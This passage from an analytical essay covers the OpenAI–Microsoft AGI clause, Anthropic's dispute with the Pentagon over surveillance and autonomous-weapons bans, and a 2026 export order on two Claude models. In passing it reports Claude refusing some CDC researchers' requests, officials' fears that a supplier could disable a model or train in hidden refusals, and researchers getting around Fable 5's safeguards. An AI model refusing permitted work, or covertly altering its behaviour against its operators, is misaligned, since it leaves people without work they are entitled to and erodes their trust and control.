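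In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced new terms, under which it would share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap that The Information put at $38 billion. The announcement didn't mention the expert panel. Willison read the new wording as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

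| Question | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has built AGI? | OpenAI, reportedly under a profit test from 2023 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | The answer no longer affects Microsoft's licence or payments |
| Can Microsoft use models built after AGI? | No | Yes, until 2032 | Yes, until 2032, but without exclusive rights |
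| How long does OpenAI share revenue with Microsoft? | Terms not fully public | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap |
| Can Microsoft build AGI itself? | Restricted | Yes, with limits on computing power if it uses OpenAI's technology | No change announced |

OpenAI was in a much stronger position by 2026 than in 2019. Its revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and it signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business within a week of the October settlement. In April 2026 it used this strength to win the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider, but not to restore the limits on what Microsoft could do with AGI. Better outside options help a junior partner protect a commitment only if its leaders still want to, and by then OpenAI's leaders seem to have cared more about reaching new customers than about restoring those limits.

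### The owners' case

Microsoft took a risk on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to take scarce computing power away from its own researchers. He called the decision a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was taking on a "massive dependency" on another company's technology. Bill Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. A clause that let OpenAI end Microsoft's access by its own decision was therefore a serious threat to Microsoft's business, whatever its purpose.

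Microsoft's investment in OpenAI paid off. Quartz (2026) lists investments of $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, and reports that Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue from the relationship. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft aimed for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nadella said that the investments had worked out well "because we took the risk", and that the return could just as easily have been zero. Microsoft had known about that risk. In its 2018 term sheet, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it might never make a profit.

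Owners and investors can also be sued over a lab's promises. Microsoft was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, which sought up to $134 billion in damages. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found in May that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The case never settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, but it showed how hard it is for even a wealthy donor to enforce a nonprofit's original purpose years later.

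Investors have reason to be sceptical of a lab's safety claims too. OpenAI would have gained financially by declaring AGI early, since it could then have stopped sharing its best technology. Its cap on profits was also looser than it sounded. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted in 2019 that the cap was larger than the value of 90 per cent of public companies, and doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". DeepMind's founders could be suspected of self-interest as well, since they would have gained more control over a lab that Google was paying for. Both labs' concerns may have been sincere, but Google and Microsoft could not easily tell.

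### Why the terms weakened

| | DeepMind, 2014 | DeepMind, 2021 | OpenAI, 2019 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and computing | Needed both, but was still independent | Depended on Google for both | Needed billions of dollars | Needed funding that depended on Microsoft's approval |
| Alternatives | Facebook was reportedly interested | None without Google's consent | Had used Amazon and Google before | Several cloud suppliers, but Microsoft could still block its restructuring |
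| Staff | Part of what Google was buying | Could resign, but could not take the lab with them | Microsoft wanted access to their work | Had sided with Altman against the board in 2023 |
| Enforcement | Unpublished sale contract | Founders worked for the company they would have to sue | Contract between separate companies | Same two companies could rewrite the contract |

OpenAI's written terms lasted longer than DeepMind's, mainly because OpenAI remained a separate company. Microsoft couldn't remove the AGI clause without OpenAI's agreement, so it had to offer something in exchange, whereas Google could end the talks with DeepMind by refusing. But the people the clause was supposed to protect were not parties to the contract, so they had no say, and OpenAI and Microsoft could trade the clause away whenever both found it convenient.

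Neither lab had protection comparable to New Zealand's nuclear law, which only Parliament can change. A closer equivalent would be a veto held by an outside body that depends on neither company for money or jobs. OpenAI's nonprofit board came closest, but it oversaw a company whose staff and investors could leave together. The expert panel was formally independent, but the companies made it irrelevant six months after creating it.

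Some of Google's most experienced researchers are now making a similar attempt. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google will be its cloud provider and one of its investors.

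## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, refused to let the US Department of Defense use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Federal courts have since struck down most of these measures but upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic has kept both limits, while its competitors have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

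### What each side wanted

Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on most military uses of AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for defence customers let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy also allowed weapons development, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) in RedState, a conservative outlet. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system could identify a target, decide to attack it and fire without a human decision. Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

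Anthropic gave different reasons for its two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company also considers domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In a court brief supporting Anthropic, the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and called existing law inadequate. If the law is inadequate, the Pentagon could keep a promise to act lawfully and still do much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

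Hegseth believed that a supplier should have no say over what the military does within the law. In January 2026 he ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later wrote that the company might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the banned purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Accepting the bans might therefore have changed little in practice, but it would have exempted one supplier from a rule that Hegseth meant to apply to all suppliers. Washington had a similar reason to be firm with New Zealand in 1985, when it worried more about what other allies would ask for next than about New Zealand's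 harbours.

### From partnership to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of its work. Both bans were in force throughout. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, found no sign that the Pentagon had regarded the bans as a security risk before the dispute.

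In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. From December, Amodei and Michael exchanged arguments and draft contract language by email. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

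At a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic offered to allow exceptions to its bans. Michael understood this to mean that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for one, and he later cited the offer as evidence that Anthropic wanted to approve military operations. Anthropic presumably meant the offer as a concession, but it made the bans harder to defend, because deciding on each exception would involve the company in individual operations in a way that a fixed rule does not.

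A military operation in January added to the suspicion. RedState, citing media reports that Anthropic gave the court, identifies it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon says an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation in a conversation with another military software supplier. Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about reliability, the law or morality. Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to the use.

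Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

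These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the military would be safer without Claude and the second implied that it needed Claude. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that Hegseth would not carry out both, although either would have been serious. On 26 February, Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept its terms.

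### The punishment

Shortly before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and gave the Pentagon and other agencies with Claude in their systems six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws.

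| Measure | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Judge Lin blocked the agencies from carrying it out in March and ruled against most of them in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | Banned them from all business with Anthropic | Judge Lin blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
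| Designation under section 3252, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from the military's national security systems | Judge Lin blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
| Designation under section 4713, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | The D.C. Circuit upheld it in September |

The order to contractors was potentially the most damaging. In the bargaining formula from the first section, a dominant partner can improve its position by making the junior partner's alternatives worse. Anthropic's alternative to military work was its much larger commercial business, and many of its customers and suppliers also sell to the military. Read literally, the order would have covered the cloud companies whose computers Anthropic uses. Hegseth tried to cut off Anthropic's trade with private companies that had nothing to do with the dispute, whereas Washington did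 not restrict trade when it punished New Zealand.

The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. They also told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Hegseth never withdrew the order, so it could still scare customers away even if a court would never enforce it. Several law firms advised military contractors that it might be best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

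The talks also continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had signed a memo describing the company as an unacceptable threat to national security. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days.

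### Two laws and two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of Title 10, after becoming concerned in 2010 that the global technology industry exposed military systems to attack. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, dates from 2018 and applies across the government. Challenges to its use go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and no other court can hear them. Anthropic therefore challenged the section 4713 designation there and everything else before Judge Lin in San Francisco. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the two designations rested on separate authorities.

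| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What can the Pentagon do? | Exclude the supplier from sensitive national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
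| What must it do first? | Find that milder measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | Find that milder measures are not reasonably available, and hear the supplier first unless the matter is urgent |

Neither law mentions a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. The government argued that the refusal was evidence of a risk, since a company that objected to some military uses might secretly build its objections into a future model. Anthropic replied that both laws were about hidden attacks and that it had stated its limits openly.

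### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended all the measures before her. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech.

To win on that point, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Most of Lin's evidence came from the government. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Michael had written in his memo that the company had become a greater threat partly because it was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, and Lin found that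 it had not proved this. In her view, officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

She also thought the official explanation was a pretext. Someone who feared sabotage would hardly have threatened to force Anthropic to supply the military, or told the company after designating it that a deal was close. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and in his next statement, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from future updates. By August the government had accepted that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

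The designation also did not meet the requirements of section 3252. Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had not explained why it could not just stop buying from Anthropic. Its own rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin also ruled that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. She rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

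In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over the technology's lawful military uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. Two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit case took a similar view a month later.

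### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war. But the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so it agreed to hear the case quickly.

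On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. His argument depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates its product, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. He wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its motive.

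The majority relied on two incidents that had not impressed Lin. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin noted that the CDC had been using the commercial model, which had more restrictions, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The other incident was the disagreement over the January operation. The majority thought both made it reasonable to fear that Claude might fail when soldiers' lives depended on it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court asked only whether the Pentagon's judgement was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour.

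Katsas had pressed the point about future models at the hearing in May, telling Anthropic's lawyer that AI three months from then would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. This concern is harder to dismiss than the claim about a remote switch. A supplier can train a new model in ways that tests might miss, and the Pentagon would want each new version. But the concern applies to every AI company, and the Pentagon can test a new model and decline to install it.

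The majority held that milder measures would not have been enough because checking every system that used Claude would have been slow and uncertain. The Pentagon had skipped the hearing that section 4713 normally requires, but Katsas thought a hearing would have made no difference. He also rejected the claim of retaliation because Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without punishment, and the Pentagon had acted only when the company refused a contract term.

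Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only hostile or deceptive acts, because the phrase ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked, even if the restriction was lawful and applied in good faith.

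National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives examples that support her warning. Many software companies can cut off a customer that does not pay, and most can send updates that change how a program works. Under the majority's definition, either ability could count as a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The best defence of the ruling is that section 4713 uses "any person" where the older law uses "adversary", a difference that Congress presumably intended. But that difference settles only who can create a risk, not whether an openly declared restriction is one.

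### Where the rulings conflict

Lin and Katsas interpreted different laws, and their interpretations can both be right. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's. But they disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, while Katsas found that they had reacted to its refusal. The record contains good evidence for both findings. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic, while the publicity better explains why it did so with a presidential order and a security label instead of an ordinary cancellation.

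On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers practically every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the government (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

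Lin issued a permanent injunction in August, so Anthropic may still work for other federal agencies. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Anthropic's section 4713 designation remains in force while the rehearing request is pending. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Pentagon's deadline for ending all its activities with Anthropic is 30 September, and contractors have to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

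### Whether the Pentagon could replace Claude

Hegseth had alternatives to Anthropic. Liang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* that OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February, hours after Trump's order. Google also reached an agreement during 2026. Axios reports that other model developers accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused. If these developers had insisted on the same two bans as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had to accept the bans or do without the best American models.

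OpenAI's agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked to the press. He had lost a customer to OpenAI hours earlier, so his description is hardly neutral. But a safety layer does differ from a contractual ban. A ban forbids a use even if the model would perform it, but it works only if the customer chooses to obey it. A safety layer presumably uses software to block some requests, which may catch obvious misuse but cannot easily detect what the customer is doing with the answers.

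At the May hearing, Katsas asked why Anthropic had not built its weapons ban into Claude. According to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach*, the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said this was not yet possible because the model would need information on whether a human was involved in the decision. A request to identify vehicles in a photograph looks much the same whether the result goes to an officer or a missile.

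If training a model to refuse requests is manipulation, as the D.C. Circuit reasoned, then a safety layer that blocks requests fits the definition at least as well as a contractual ban the supplier cannot enforce. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" in these agreements but trains its model to refuse some of them could therefore be designated too if it fell out with the Pentagon.

Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months to replace Claude, during which Anthropic had to keep supplying a product that they called a danger. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction when it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

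The government also found a newer Anthropic model harder to do without. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, which it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Anthropic apparently did not require an end to the designation in exchange for access. It briefed officials before the release and offered resources to help secure important software at no cost to national security customers. This may have helped it in court, since Lin cited the discussions as evidence that the government did not really consider the company a saboteur, but it did not persuade the Pentagon to withdraw the designation.

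### Google's easier exit in 2018

Google suffered no comparable punishment when it let its contract for Project Maven, the drone-footage programme, expire after its employees protested. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

The Pentagon responded more mildly to Google partly because Google asked for nothing and left when it finished its contract, so the Pentagon didn't have to accept a restriction on how it used the technology. Anthropic wanted to remain a supplier and keep its restrictions. The Pentagon had also come to depend on Claude more than it ever depended on Google's image analysis. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks, and other contractors had built Claude into their products. Removing Claude was therefore a much bigger job, and officials had more reason to resent having to choose between losing it and accepting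 Anthropic's restrictions.

This comparison doesn't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic also offered to leave. If the Pentagon had accepted Amodei's offer to help it move to another supplier, the dispute could have ended much as Maven did. Hegseth also chose to punish the company, which reflected the politics of 2026. He had just made "any lawful use" a department-wide rule, the dispute was in the newspapers, and the administration regarded Anthropic as a political opponent. Google's exit shows that the Pentagon can lose an AI supplier without treating it as an enemy, but a company can't count on the next administration to do the same.

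### Costs and gains

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic therefore risked a punishment far larger than the contract it was negotiating, since even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement.

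The courts made the full ban much less likely. Under the refusal condition from the first section, a junior partner weighs the value of its commitment against the punishment it expects. Suppose Anthropic would lose 100 from the full ban and 10 from exclusion from Pentagon work alone. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that courts allow the full ban, an 80 per cent chance that they allow only the exclusion and a 10 per cent chance that they allow neither, its expected loss is 18. Without courts, it would be 100. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company with legal rights against its own government can risk a refusal that might ruin a foreign supplier.

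The actual losses are harder to estimate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Military Times reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions, but the estimate Anthropic gave Lin was a forecast of what would happen if the full ban took effect, and her injunction stopped most of the ban within a month. A separate order on exports in June makes the effect on later sales even harder to isolate.

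The exclusion does not seem to have deterred investors. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion since then, and doubted that the label had harmed its reputation much. Lin answered a similar argument by saying that the company had done well because her injunction protected it. Both may be partly right, although demand for AI probably affected the valuation more than the label or the injunction did.

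The refusal also won Anthropic some support. Liang reports, citing the analytics firm Appfigures, that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. Downloads are a crude measure of public opinion, since some people must have been curious about an app in the news. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. The fifteen came from Catholic theologians, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google, among others. Leon Panetta, who as defense secretary eased the restrictions on New Zealand's warships in 2012, joined one of them. TechNet (2026) and other industry associations, whose members compete with Anthropic or sell to the military themselves, opposed using a security label in a contract dispute. Some conservatives agreed, and National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did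 Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the label "plain old bullying".

There is little sign that the refusal changed what the military does. Anthropic kept its own model out of two uses that the Pentagon said it had no plans for. The Pentagon kept its "any lawful use" clause and found suppliers that accepted it, so the refusal did not limit its use of AI in general. If it later decides to use AI for either purpose, Anthropic will not be among the suppliers it has to persuade. Anthropic may have had more influence while it was still a supplier and could answer officials' questions about how its models fail. But if it had given up the bans to keep that influence, it would have had less reason to expect officials to take its other limits seriously.

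### Who should set the limits

The strongest objection to Anthropic's position is that voters elect a president and a Congress to decide how the country fights, and nobody elected Amodei. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority made a version of this argument, leaving the president and his defense secretary to weigh the competing risks. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said Anthropic was demanding "an operational veto" based on its own view of which uses were acceptable.

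Anthropic answered that the government could buy from someone else. Dunbar made this argument at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A company that declines to sell for a certain use does not stop the government from pursuing that use by other means. Even Thayer, who sided with the Pentagon, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he rejects a supplier staying in a critical role while keeping control over lawful uses.

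The reply is convincing only while the military has other suppliers. If the few companies able to build the most advanced models all imposed the same limits, their contracts would restrict the military much as a law does, but without a vote in Congress. In February 2026 the military did have other suppliers, because Anthropic's competitors had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. The government also had a more open way to deal with a supplier it could not replace, the Defense Production Act. Hegseth threatened to use it but did not.

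The objection also applies more to the surveillance ban than to the ban on autonomous weapons. Anthropic defended the weapons ban mainly as a judgement about its product, and manufacturers often say what their products are not fit for. Katsas himself asked the government what was wrong with such a restriction if the model was "not reliable enough to tell it which bombs to drop". The Pentagon could reply that it tests each model before using it and can judge reliability for itself. The surveillance ban rests more on a view about citizens' rights, so it is easier to accuse the company of making policy. But elected officials have an obvious interest in being able to watch voters, so the case for leaving limits on surveillance entirely to the executive is weak.

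Congress could settle both questions by law. So far, they depend on Hegseth's contract clause and on each company's willingness to refuse it. If the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 stands, a company that refuses can lose its subcontracts with other military suppliers as well as its own contract, which will make further refusals less likely.

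## The June 2026 export order and the options of middle powers

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government, which had wanted fewer limits on Claude in the Pentagon dispute, now wanted more caution, and Anthropic thought it was overstating the risk. The two sides settled within three weeks, but America's allies, who had no part in the dispute, had also lost access. The episode gave new urgency to the question of what middle powers can do about their dependence on American AI. A middle power here is a state or bloc that hosts few or no leading AI developers but has a market, suppliers or institutions that matter to such developers.

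### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

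The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. It applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave no details of its security concern in its letter.

The department relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and the other lets officials require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using such powers against all foreigners. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that letting foreigners use software over the internet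 was not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the order.

Anthropic, which had taken the Pentagon to court in March, obeyed this order the same day and negotiated. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, though only through a transparent process set out in law. It also had far more to lose by waiting, because the order took its best product away from every customer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company was preparing to go public and that investors would not like the government being able to turn off its models at will. A settlement was also easier because Anthropic could improve a safeguard without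 giving up a principle, whereas compromising on its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would have meant giving one up.

### The settlement

On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day.

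In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company described its side of the bargain more fully in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

- American officials will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before a wide release.
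- Anthropic will tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and share its reports on malicious users before publishing them.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Much of this was a small concession for Anthropic, which had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years and had long wanted common rules for all developers. But the government gained a regular opportunity to object before a model comes out, and it was seeking the same from other developers. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. OpenAI complied, but said that this should not become "the long-term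 default". Within a month, two of the leading American developers had held back a model at the government's demand, although Congress had passed no law on the subject.

### Whether the risk justified the order

Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models and found that several less capable ones, including some from competitors, could do the same things. It concluded that the weakness did not expose the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government published no evidence for its own view, and outsiders could not read the letter. Tech Policy Press notes that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it ordinary defensive research. It also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

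The government's own testers may have come closer to Anthropic's view. According to the company, specialists at the Commerce Department examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong. That makes a worldwide withdrawal look excessive in hindsight, but on 12 June the model had been public for three days and officials could not yet have known the result. Stopping a product first and checking it afterwards is reasonable if the possible harm is great and the interruption is short.

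A licence based on nationality was a strange response to the weakness, because an American criminal could have exploited it as easily as a foreign one. The remedy was an improved filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government could have asked for the filter without an export order, and it may have tried something similar. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

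### What the allies lost

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The shutdown also affected software that banks and law firms use. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an analysis by two security specialists at the University of Surrey, describes businesses whose work stopped mid-task, mostly with no right to compensation. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the order bound Anthropic and the platforms could not prevent the shutdown.

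The order probably did little direct damage. Few organisations can have come to depend heavily on models after three days, Anthropic's older models kept working, and Americans lost the new ones as well. The partial release of 26 June was more worrying for allies, because American organisations could again use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their software while Anthropic was still negotiating on 30 June over access for its foreign partners. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that attackers can often get nearly equivalent tools by misusing commercial accounts or removing the safeguards from models that anyone can download. A country may therefore face more capable attackers while its defenders wait for permission to use the best models.

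Allies have few alternatives to American suppliers. The European Union gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to figures Nolan cites. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence to the chokepoints that Farrell and Newman found in finance. Europeans, however, share control of financial messaging but not of Claude, so the United States could impose the export order with a letter to one American company.

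### How the allies responded

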